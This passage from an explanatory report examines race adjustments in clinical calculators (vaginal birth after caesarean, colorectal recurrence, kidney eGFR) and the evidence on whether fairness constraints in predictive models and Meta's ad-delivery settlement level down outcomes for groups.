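Vyas and colleagues do not want doctors to ignore race, because data by race expose unequal care. They ask developers to check whether a race adjustment has strong statistical support and a plausible causal explanation, and whether it would reduce or increase inequality. Some adjustments fail the statistical check. A score for kidney stones gives 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but race did not predict stones when other researchers tested the score. For most of the tools, though, Vyas and colleagues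 describe possible harms but do not measure any.

### The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another one or try to give birth vaginally. A successful vaginal birth means a faster recovery and fewer complications, but a failed attempt ends in unplanned surgery. In 2007 an American research network published a calculator that estimates the chance of success from a woman's age, body mass index, previous births, the reason for her earlier caesarean, and her race or ethnicity.

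The calculator adds up a number for each of these facts to get the logarithm of the odds of success. It subtracts 0.671 if the woman is Black and 0.680 if she is Hispanic, about three quarters of what it adds for an earlier vaginal birth. Either subtraction roughly halves her odds, since

e^(−0.671) ≈ 0.51

Suppose a white woman has a 70% chance of success, or odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. A Black woman with the same history has odds of 2.33 × 0.51 = 1.19, or a 54% chance. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a Dominican patient who is both Black and Hispanic should get both corrections, which would lower her chance to 38%. They also point out that the developers left out marital status and type of insurance, although both correlated with success in the original data.

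Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Racism*, studied how four American practices used the calculator in 2019 and 2020. They interviewed 17 obstetricians and midwives and 31 patients, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. One practice's policy was to offer a vaginal birth only to patients who scored above 63%. The woman in the example would qualify if she were white but not if she were Black. Clinicians had a medical reason for cut-offs, because women who attempted a vaginal birth with a score below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled surgery. One patient with a Hispanic mother and a white father could score 40% or 56%, depending on which box the doctor ticked. A Black patient with a score of 25% said that her doctor went straight to scheduling a caesarean and explained the role of race only when pressed.

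Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients. Their interviews show how this could happen, but 31 patients are too few to show how often it did. In 2021 the network released a version that uses chronic high blood pressure instead of race and ethnicity, according to *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025) compared births across the United States before and after the change and found that neither attempts nor successful vaginal births became more common in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups (*Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*). Some of the clinicians in Rubashkin and colleagues' study had already stopped using the calculator or were entering every patient as white, which may be part of the reason.

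In this case, accuracy is also an argument against the old formula. Among women who attempted a vaginal birth in Hikade and colleagues' national data, 77.2% of white women succeeded, compared with 75.0% of Hispanic women, 71.0% of Asian women and 67.0% of Black women. Hispanic women's odds of success were therefore about 0.89 times those of white women, and Black women's were about 0.60 times, but the calculator used about 0.51 for both. The comparison is rough because these figures are not adjusted for age or health. But *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery calculator* reports that the old version underestimated success for Black and Hispanic patients at a large city hospital. The new version is about as accurate overall. However, Coots and colleagues note that its developers did not publish its accuracy by race, so it could be too optimistic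 for Black women.

### The case for using race

The economist Charles Manski argues that race-free formulas would harm patients of all races. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, considers a doctor who knows some facts about a patient, x, such as age and test results, and could also use the patient's race, z. Let P(x) be the risk among all patients with the same x, and P(x, z) the risk among those who also have the same race. The race-free risk is an average:

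P(x) = sum over all groups of (the group's share of patients with x) × P(x, z)

If race predicts the disease, this average is too high for some groups and too low for others. Suppose 1,000 patients at the imaginary hospital have identical test results, but 800 belong to group A and have a 40% risk, while 200 belong to group B and have a 70% risk. The race-free risk is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. This is below the treatment threshold of 50%, so doctors treat nobody, and group B loses 200 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 40 units of net benefit. If group A had 600 of the patients and group B had 400, the average would be 52%. Doctors would treat everybody, and group A would lose 60 units through unnecessary treatment. The risk estimate is especially likely to be wrong for a small minority, because the average is closer to the majority's risk.

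In each version of the example, only one group loses, but neither can gain from the race-free score. Across patients with many different test results, both groups are likely to lose somewhere, which is what Manski means by harm to patients of all races. Other health economists, including Basu and Meltzer, had already used the same reasoning to value extra information about a patient. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani reach the same conclusion in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* when they extend the model to include preventive measures against the social causes of disease.

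In response to the arguments for removing race from medical formulas, Manski says that a formula can use race to make predictions whether race is social or biological, and without a causal explanation. A breast cancer calculator uses whether a woman's mother or sisters had the disease, and nobody first has to work out how much of the link comes from genes and how much from a shared environment. He also argues that using race shouldn't make care less fair if doctors use it to choose what is best for each patient. Some patients may take offence, which Manski finds understandable given American history, but he knows of no research on how many do or whether they would still object if the health benefits were large.

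Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that someone who cares about equality should still use the most accurate predictor, and should promote equality through how they use the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In data on college admissions, they found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency. On this view, a doctor who wanted to give a disadvantaged group more care would lower the threshold for that group and still use race to find the members who need care most.

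Briggs (2022), in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, replies to Manski that race differs from other inputs because it stands in for many other explanations of why people fall ill. Manski's result also depends on the strong assumptions that doctors know the true risk for each group, do what is best for each patient, and can treat one patient without affecting another. The practice with the 63% cut-off did not meet the second assumption, since its policy ignored how much a woman wanted a vaginal birth. Kidney transplants do not meet the third, because there are too few kidneys.

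### A test with colorectal cancer

The first assumption, that doctors know the true risks, is hard to satisfy when a group is small. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at a Californian health organisation between 2008 and 2013. They built four models to predict whose cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could watch those patients more closely. They tested each model on patients whose data had not been used to fit it. The first model left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let race and ethnicity change the effect of every input, and the fourth did the same by fitting a separate model for each group.

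The model without race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its calibration slope for them was 1.51, where 1 is ideal, so it overestimated the risk of low-risk Black patients and underestimated the risk of high-risk ones. Including race brought the slope to 1.09.

The table compares these two models, assuming doctors closely follow every patient whose predicted risk is above 5%. This threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary follow-ups for each recurrence found. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of what perfect predictions would achieve.

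| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
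| Net benefit without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of following everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make predictions less accurate for minority patients and lead to worse care. The calibration results and false negative rates support this conclusion. With race in the model, doctors would miss a smaller share of recurrences in all three minority groups.

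The net benefit figures are less favourable to including race, which raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for white and Black patients. Among Black patients, doctors would find about one more recurrence but carry out nearly 50 more unnecessary follow-ups, when finding one recurrence justifies only 19. Among white patients, they would avoid about 100 unnecessary follow-ups but miss about 10 more recurrences. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using any of the four models.

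This doesn't refute Manski's argument, which is about true risks. Khor and colleagues had to estimate risks from perhaps 60 to 75 recurrences among Asian patients and a similar number among Black patients. The differences in net benefit are small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate that better calibration does not guarantee better decisions. The two models that relied most heavily on race also ranked patients less accurately overall than the model without race, most likely because there were too few patients to estimate so many separate effects.

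### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is over whether less care is a harm. A widely used fracture calculator multiplies an American woman's estimated risk by 0.43 if she is Black. Vyas and colleagues worry that this may delay treatment for weak bones. But if the lower figure is accurate, it spares many Black women a drug they probably don't need. Only data on how many Black women go on to break bones can settle which description is right. A calculator's effect on how much care a group gets is poor evidence either way.

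Both sides would prefer to measure whatever race stands in for. Manski expects that knowing patients' DNA and surroundings might one day make race useless as a predictor. Vyas and colleagues mention a proposal to judge donated kidneys by the APOL1 gene instead of the donor's race. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes replaced race with other variables without losing accuracy for any group. The two sides disagree about what to do until better measures are available. Manski would keep race wherever it improves predictions. Vyas and colleagues say, in discussing kidney function, that doctors should favour the practice that may reduce inequality while the cause of a racial difference is uncertain. Their advice makes sense when errors in either direction are about equally harmful, but it could hurt Black patients if removing race led to dangerous overtreatment.

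Whether a formula should use race also depends on its purpose. A model that predicts whether a cancer will return should include any extra risk that racism has caused for a Black patient, so that the doctor watches the patient more closely. Kidney and lung formulas instead estimate how well an organ is working. American devices that test breathing have lowered the expected result for Black patients by 10–15%. If pollution or poverty has damaged people's lungs, a lower standard can make the damage look normal. A racial adjustment can still be right if a test's error differs between groups, which researchers can check where they have a direct measurement for comparison.

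The vaginal birth calculator falls between the two. It predicts whether a vaginal birth will succeed, but that depends partly on when an obstetrician decides to stop labour and operate. If obstetricians lose patience sooner with Black women, a model trained on their records will predict more failures for Black women, and a cut-off based on those predictions will stop some of them from attempting a vaginal birth. Even an accurate prediction could be a poor guide to a woman's chances with better care.

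Stigma is harder to weigh because neither side has measured it. The patient who could score 40% or 56% was "infuriated" that her score depended on how white she looked. Manski asks supporters of removing race to show that the social benefit is greater than the harm to patients' health. When that harm is tiny, as in the diabetes example, even a modest loss of trust or dignity might outweigh it. Supporters need much stronger evidence where race changes the estimated risk by half, as in the fracture calculator.

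### What US law requires and how far removal has gone

American law leaves the question open. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying it to tools that guide patient care. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The rule does not ban race as an input, so a hospital could try to comply either by removing race or by showing that it makes a tool more accurate for minority patients.

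The duty to identify and correct such tools took effect on 1 May 2025. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court later struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). The duties on decision tools survived the ruling, and HHS (2026) announced on 1 June that the rule's core protections remain in effect. How strictly HHS will enforce the duties on these tools is uncertain. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the department had taken down several online compliance guides and was reorganising.

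Most of the changes to remove race from medical formulas have come through medical societies and hospitals. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Obstetrics and kidney medicine acted by 2021, earlier than most, because the biological case for their adjustments was especially weak, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. Heart medicine followed, and race-free equations for heart risk became standard in March 2026, according to a doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

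Many other tools have changed little. A study described in the magazine For The Record in 2025 found 48 clinical calculators that included race, and developers had removed it from only seven, including those for vaginal birth, kidney function, lung function and urinary infections in children. Even after developers revise a formula, hospitals have to adopt it. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the race-free kidney equation five years after its release. The California Health Care Foundation blames divided responsibility, because doctors, software vendors, medical societies and insurers each control part of the system and none of them can change a tool everywhere.

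## Do error-rate constraints leave the protected group worse off?

The theorems and worked examples show that equalising error rates can harm a group, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have imposed constraints on real models and compared each group's results with and without them. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran the first large test on medical models in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*.

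The researchers used three sets of American records, covering about 199,000 hospital patients at Stanford, 8.1 million people in an insurance database and 26,000 intensive care patients. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex or by age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each combination, they trained models with a penalty on differences between groups, based on demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. Each penalty had two versions, one comparing the groups' average scores and the other comparing the full distributions, and they tried every version at ten strengths.

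With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity made predictions steadily worse for every group. The models ranked patients less accurately, and their scores generally became less well calibrated. The penalties narrowed differences between groups mostly by making predictions worse for everyone. Without a penalty, calibration had been good. In the Stanford model for readmission, the average error in predicted risk was below one percentage point in every racial and ethnic group. The same model's ranking accuracy varied much more between groups. It gave a readmitted patient a higher score than a patient who was not readmitted 78% of the time among Asian patients, 71% among white patients and 66% among Black patients.

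A model can satisfy these penalties by giving everybody nearly the same score. In one case, a strong equal opportunity penalty almost eliminated the differences between age groups' scores, but the model became much worse at ranking patients of every age. A penalty can also widen the gap it is meant to close. In the readmission model, the strongest equal opportunity penalty left a slightly larger gap between men and women than no penalty did.

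Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties might exaggerate the losses, because other ways of imposing a constraint may reduce accuracy less. They conclude that constraining a model to achieve group fairness "may actively work against" health equity. The experiment measured only scores, so it doesn't show whether any patient would have received worse treatment.

### Heart risk and the decision to prescribe statins

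Heart disease allows a better test of decisions, because American cardiologists have published thresholds for treatment. They recommend that doctors consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%.

In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018) tried to build a heart risk model with similar error rates across groups. They used adversarial learning, in which a second model is trained to predict a patient's group from the risk score while the first is trained to prevent it. Among people with the same outcome, the method made scores similar across several groups at once. Some of the same researchers later examined what equalised odds would mean for doctors who follow the guidelines.

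This experiment used the records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 and penalised differences in error rates between four groups at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds. The groups were Black women, Black men, women of all other races, and men of all other races. At the lower threshold, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates across the groups from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The model still ranked people almost as well as before, but its scores no longer matched their risks.

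| | Ordinary training | Equalised odds penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk of people with a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk of people with a score of 20% | 19.4% | 43.6% |

The last figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 33% to 54%, because few people had scores that high. Even so, a doctor who trusted the constrained model would offer statins to many people whose real risk was well below 7.5%. The same doctor would not consider a high-intensity statin for a patient with a real risk of 30%, because that patient's score would be below 20%. These errors were roughly the same size in all four groups, so they would have affected Black patients too.

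The researchers also recalibrated the ordinary model separately for each group. At the 7.5% threshold, this brought the scores closer to each group's actual risk but nearly doubled the spread in false negative rates, from 2.0 to 3.8 points. A hospital that chose the model with the smaller spread would therefore have chosen the one less suited to the guidelines.

In their 2022 study, Pfohl and colleagues also estimated the net benefit of statin decisions for groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, and for people with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis. They assumed that statins prevent the same fraction of heart attacks and strokes at every level of risk, so people at high risk gain the most. They compared models trained in the ordinary way to models trained with fairness penalties or with methods that try to improve predictions for the worst-served group. The fairness methods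 typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of research on such trade-offs, notes that the study recommends against adding fairness goals to training, which is clearer advice than most papers in the review give.

The 2022 study also calculated net benefit after adjusting the threshold for poor calibration. This separates the loss caused by miscalibrated scores from the loss caused by ranking patients' risk less accurately. A doctor who knew that a score of 20% meant a risk of 44% could undo much of the first loss by using a lower cut-off for high-intensity statins. But if training has made the model worse at ranking patients by risk, changing the cut-off can't restore the lost information.

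Finding no extra benefit does not show harm, since a group might do equally well under both kinds of training. Pfohl and colleagues also state that the result holds only if the records measure the outcome equally well in every group and doctors can choose the threshold without being constrained by limited resources.

### Large models that already fit their training data

Neural networks that classify photographs are often large enough to fit their training examples almost perfectly, which creates a further problem for error-rate constraints. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain it by dividing a group's error into three parts:

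error = label noise + bias + variance

Label noise is error due to inconsistent labels. Bias is error that remains because the model can't fit the pattern in the data, and variance is the extra error the model makes on new examples. In a simple model, noise and bias are usually the largest parts. Both show up in the training data, so a penalty can act on them. In a large model trained on photographs with one label each, both are close to zero, which leaves

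gap between groups ≈ |variance in group A − variance in group B|

This gap barely appears in the training data. Suppose a model labels every training photograph correctly, but only 95% of new photographs of women and 90% of new photographs of men. A penalty calculated on the training photographs has no gap to correct. It can still narrow the gap on new photographs by making the model worse in general, perhaps lowering accuracy to 85% for both groups. In the extreme, a model that guesses at random satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

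Zietlow and colleagues tested common fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as eyeglasses. They compared accuracy for people labelled male and everyone else, averaged over 13 features. Every existing method they tried lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, although most improved the standard fairness measures. This is worse than the usual levelling down, in which only the better-off group loses accuracy.

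The researchers then generated new training photographs for whichever group the model served worst, by blending similar faces. With 10,000 original photographs, this raised the worse-served group's accuracy slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap between groups in the share of true cases found grew from 23 to 25 percentage points. Someone choosing between the two models by that gap would have picked the one trained without the new photographs, which was less accurate for that group.

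The method helped more when the researchers used all 160,000 photographs and defined four groups by sex and by whether the person had the feature in question. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. In other tests, much of the gain was available without any fairness method. Standard random distortions of the training photographs raised the worse-served group's accuracy by about one point, twice as much as the blended faces did alone.

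In later work, Mittelstadt and colleagues, who include one of the CelebA researchers, narrowed the claim. They say that enforcing equality may not level down if, for example, the model is too simple to treat the groups differently or the process of selecting it failed. The CelebA result is therefore strong evidence about large models that fit their training data, but much weaker evidence about a risk score with ten inputs.

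### What the 94.2% figure counts

Hardt and colleagues' procedure for equalised odds avoids the problem with training data, because it leaves the trained model unchanged and sets each group's thresholds afterwards on separate data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested it on a large American household survey. The models predicted income, employment, public health insurance coverage and whether people had recently moved. Tomar repeated the test across years, states and random samples, and in many runs hid some of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods.

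One of Tomar's main results covers only the 15,147 cases in which the procedure appeared to work, meaning that it narrowed a gap between races or between the sexes by at least one percentage point. The gap could be in error rates or in the share of people with a positive prediction. The procedure caused a hidden loss in 94.2% of these cases.

Tomar then grouped people by both race and sex, so that Black women, for example, formed their own group. A case counted as a hidden loss if the corresponding gap between these smaller groups grew by at least one point, or if accuracy for the worst-served group fell by at least half a point. Nearly all the hidden losses involved a fall in accuracy.

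| Method | Cases where a race or sex gap narrowed | Share with a hidden loss | Share using balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds thresholds | 15,147 | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| Blending examples within protected groups | 6,832 | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Blending examples across states and years | 4,829 | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Giving some training examples more weight | 4,346 | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Rerunning the ordinary model | 2,714 | 55.0% | 50.2% |

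The last row is a baseline for the others. When Tomar ran the ordinary model twice with different random samples, 55% of the apparent improvements also came with a hidden loss. Accuracy in small groups varies so much between runs that a raw rate of 55% can't show whether a fairness method causes hidden losses.

The equalised odds procedure far exceeded that baseline, reducing accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both across the population and for the worst-served group. Part of this drop is unrelated to fairness, because Tomar tuned the procedure for balanced accuracy, while the other methods optimised plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true cases found and the share of other people correctly cleared. The constraint lowered this measure too, by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group.

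Tomar also followed each group separately and found that harm was no more concentrated in one group than it would be in reruns of the ordinary model. The procedure made predictions worse for all groups. This fits the theory that one poorly predicted group can restrict all the others, since the survey has up to nine racial categories, some with few people.

But a sensible auditor would have rejected most of these versions. Only 256 of the 15,147 cases, or 1.7%, kept overall accuracy within one point of the ordinary model. Among those, the rate of hidden losses was 61.7%, but the uncertainty range of 53.5% to 70.1% includes the 55% baseline, so these cases don't show a clear effect. Tomar's results show that equalised odds thresholds usually reduced accuracy substantially in these data, but not that the versions a careful organisation might adopt would harm small groups more often than chance.

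### Meta's advertising settlement

All these experiments used past data, but a parity rule has governed a live system since 2022, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. Although the rule concerns who sees housing adverts, not error rates, a company can also satisfy it by levelling down.

Under the settlement, the people who see a housing advert must roughly match the eligible audience by race and sex. The settlement measures the mismatch, called variance, as

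½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of views|

where groups that see more adverts on Meta's platforms count for more of the eligible audience. If that audience is half men and half women, but 60% of the views go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 81% must have a variance by race below 10%. Meta's Variance Reduction System checks the figures while an advert is running, then raises or lowers the bids that Meta places for the advertiser in its auctions.

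Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought pairs of identical adverts and declared one advert in each pair to be for housing, which switched the system on. They ran 36 comparisons, using adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget.

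The system met its target, reducing variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. But the average advert reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. Without the system, the hair advert would have gone disproportionately to Black women. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw less of it when the system was on, whether the researchers compared Black with white users or women with men.

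The settlement counts views and sets no minimum for the number of people reached, so Meta could show an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman and record no variance by sex. It could also meet the 81% target by concentrating on small advertisers and exempting the largest 19% of adverts. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

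Parity was possible without the loss. When the researchers split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes research on the same trade-offs in online advertising. According to Imana and colleagues, simulations from that research show that fairness rules risk levelling down unless they also keep the total number of views from falling, which makes the platform share the burden.

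The size of these effects is uncertain. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing adverts, so the researchers had to use other products. They showed the two adverts in each pair to different people so that the adverts wouldn't compete with each other, but other advertisers may have bid more for one audience. The researchers also had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the adverts that ran with the system on. This makes the system look more compliant but doesn't affect the measured fall in reach. The study did not follow what users did next, so it doesn't show whether seeing fewer adverts caused anyone to miss out on a home or a university place.

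### Where a constraint costs little or helps

The clearest exception is in the hospital study, where a demographic parity penalty improved the Stanford readmission model for Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues report that the model then ranked a readmitted Black patient above one who was not readmitted 69% of the time, up from 66%. In some other cases, such as the same model with patients grouped by sex, demographic parity penalties hardly changed accuracy.

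The small number of Black patients may explain the improvement. Only 7,813 of the Stanford patients were Black, and about 450 of them were readmitted. With so few cases, an ordinary model may pick up accidental patterns, and a penalty that pulls the groups' scores together could suppress some of them. But the gain could also be partly luck, because it appeared at one of many settings and the test set was a tenth of the data, which would contain only about 45 readmitted Black patients.

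A constraint can also help when one simple model is used for groups with different patterns. In the earlier example, where a sign of disease in group A is a sign of health in group B, equalising the shared model's errors would make predictions better for B and worse for A. Zietlow and colleagues accept that a constraint can have this effect in models with little capacity. Separate models would still be much better for B, so the constraint helps most when a designer can't use group membership or lacks the data to fit separate models.

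The harm also depends on the method. In Tomar's tests, giving some training examples more weight barely changed overall accuracy, and hidden losses were much less common than in reruns. But it narrowed the race and sex gaps in far fewer cases than the equalised odds thresholds did, so mild interventions may be less harmful only because they have less effect overall.

Limited resources can justify treating groups differently even when the scores are accurate. If a clinic has too few places to treat everyone who would benefit, it has to set its threshold above the medically best one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* suggests that the clinic could give the most underserved group a threshold closer to the best one. That group would gain, though the clinic would usually do less good in total. This rule is designed to raise the group's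 net benefit, whereas requiring equal error rates might move the group's threshold in either direction.

The largest gap in this evidence is that, apart from the advertising study, the experiments judged models against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. If doctors missed more heart attacks in one group, a model that predicted the records accurately would underestimate that group's risk. A constraint that raised the group's scores could then look harmful when judged against those records but lead to better treatment.

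## Kidney function equations before and after race was removed

Researchers can test a race adjustment more directly in kidney medicine than in most fields, because they can measure a person's kidney function and compare it with a formula's estimate. The usual measure is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors scale it to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, and all GFR figures below are in millilitres a minute on that scale. Healthy young adults usually have a GFR above 100. A GFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, as does persistent protein in the urine. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20.

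To measure GFR, a laboratory injects a substance such as iohexol and tracks how quickly the kidneys clear it. Khader, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Kidney function estimation equations*, describe this as too complex and slow for routine care. Laboratories instead estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release at a steady rate and that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. But creatinine levels also depend on how much muscle people have and how much meat they eat, so two people with equally healthy kidneys can have different results. The formulas that convert creatinine levels into an estimated GFR (eGFR) use age and sex to account for some of these differences.

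### How race entered the equations

The first widely used American equation appeared in 1999 and came from a study of 1,628 people with kidney disease. Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants with the same measured GFR, so the equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.18. A simpler version in 2000 used 1.21. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers justified the factor by saying that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons".

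In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a more accurate equation, fitted to 8,254 people from 10 studies:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × R

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and R, the race factor, is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms let the curve change slope at κ. When creatinine is above κ, as it is in anyone with serious kidney disease, the min term equals 1 and has no effect.

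In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. Its criteria included accuracy, but also the consequences for care and whether the approach was centred on patients, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. It recommended a new equation from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They took the data behind the 2009 equation and fitted the same kind of formula again, this time without race:

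eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and κ is unchanged.

### One blood test, three results

Suppose a man of 50 has a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times κ. The equations give:

2009, not Black: 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.993^50 = 18.6

2009, Black: 18.6 × 1.159 = 21.5

2021, any race: 142 × 4^(−1.200) × 0.9938^50 = 19.7

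Patients in the US start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and more waiting time means higher priority. With the 2009 equation, this man would be building up time if he were white but not if he were Black. With the 2021 equation, he would qualify either way.

The new equation also changes when everyone else's waiting time for a transplant starts. At age 50, a Black man used to reach an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.8, and other men at about 3.4. Now all of them reach it at about 3.6. For a 50-year-old man whose eGFR on the old equation was falling by 2 a year, waiting time would start about eleven months earlier if he were Black and about seven months later if he were not.

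### Did the old equation overestimate Black patients' kidney function?

Critics of the race factor, including Obayemi and colleagues, say it gave Black patients a falsely high eGFR. Its defenders reply that it corrected a real difference in creatinine and that removing it makes the estimates too low. Inker and colleagues tested both claims on data they had not used to build the creatinine equations. The data came from 4,050 people with a directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error for each version and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

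| | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 equation, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |

In these data, the old equation overestimated Black patients' GFR, as critics said, by between 1.8 and 5.4 mL/min/1.73 m² allowing for chance. The new equation underestimates it by almost the same amount. International guidelines class a median error below 5 as small, which covers both equations. Deleting the race factor from the old equation without refitting it leaves a medium error.

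The defenders also have some evidence. The 2009 equation was right on average for both groups in the data CKD-EPI used to build it. That isn't strong support, because a formula with a race factor will almost automatically fit each race in its own training data. A second check provides stronger evidence. Laboratories had measured GFR by different methods in the old and new studies, and when Inker and colleagues adjusted for this, the equation no longer overestimated GFR in Black participants but underestimated it in everyone else.

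After the adjustment, the 2009 equation still overestimated Black participants' kidney function by about 3.2 relative to other people's. This made a later diagnosis slightly more likely for Black patients. Whether their estimates were too high in absolute terms depends on how one measures GFR. The 2021 equation has a relative error of 7.6 in the opposite direction, more than twice as large.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 Americans with kidney disease, 458 of them Black. They built their own equations and found that Black participants had a GFR about 12.8% higher than others of the same age, sex and creatinine. The plausible range is 9.7% to 15.9%. The 2009 factor is at the upper edge of that range, which fits the idea that the factor was real but somewhat too big. When the researchers left race out, the equation underestimated Black participants' GFR by 4.0, and the share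 of those participants with an estimate within 10% of the measured value fell from 42% to 31%.

For Black patients, removing race turned an overestimate into an underestimate of similar size in one study and made predictions clearly worse in the other. Hsu and colleagues' participants had an average GFR of 48, which is closer to that of the patients for whom these decisions matter. Most of Inker and colleagues' Black participants had healthy kidneys, and only 14 had a measured GFR below 30, so their results provide very little evidence of how either equation errs near 20, the level at which patients can begin accruing waiting time for a transplant.

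For non-Black people, the average error grew from 0.5 to 3.9. As in Manski's argument about race-free averages, a single equation gives estimates between those that would fit each group, closer to those for the larger group. Black people made up 31.5% of the data behind the 2021 equation. Inker and colleagues tried weighting that share from zero to 100%. Changing the weight shifted error from one group to the other but left the gap between them unchanged.

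### Why creatinine differs

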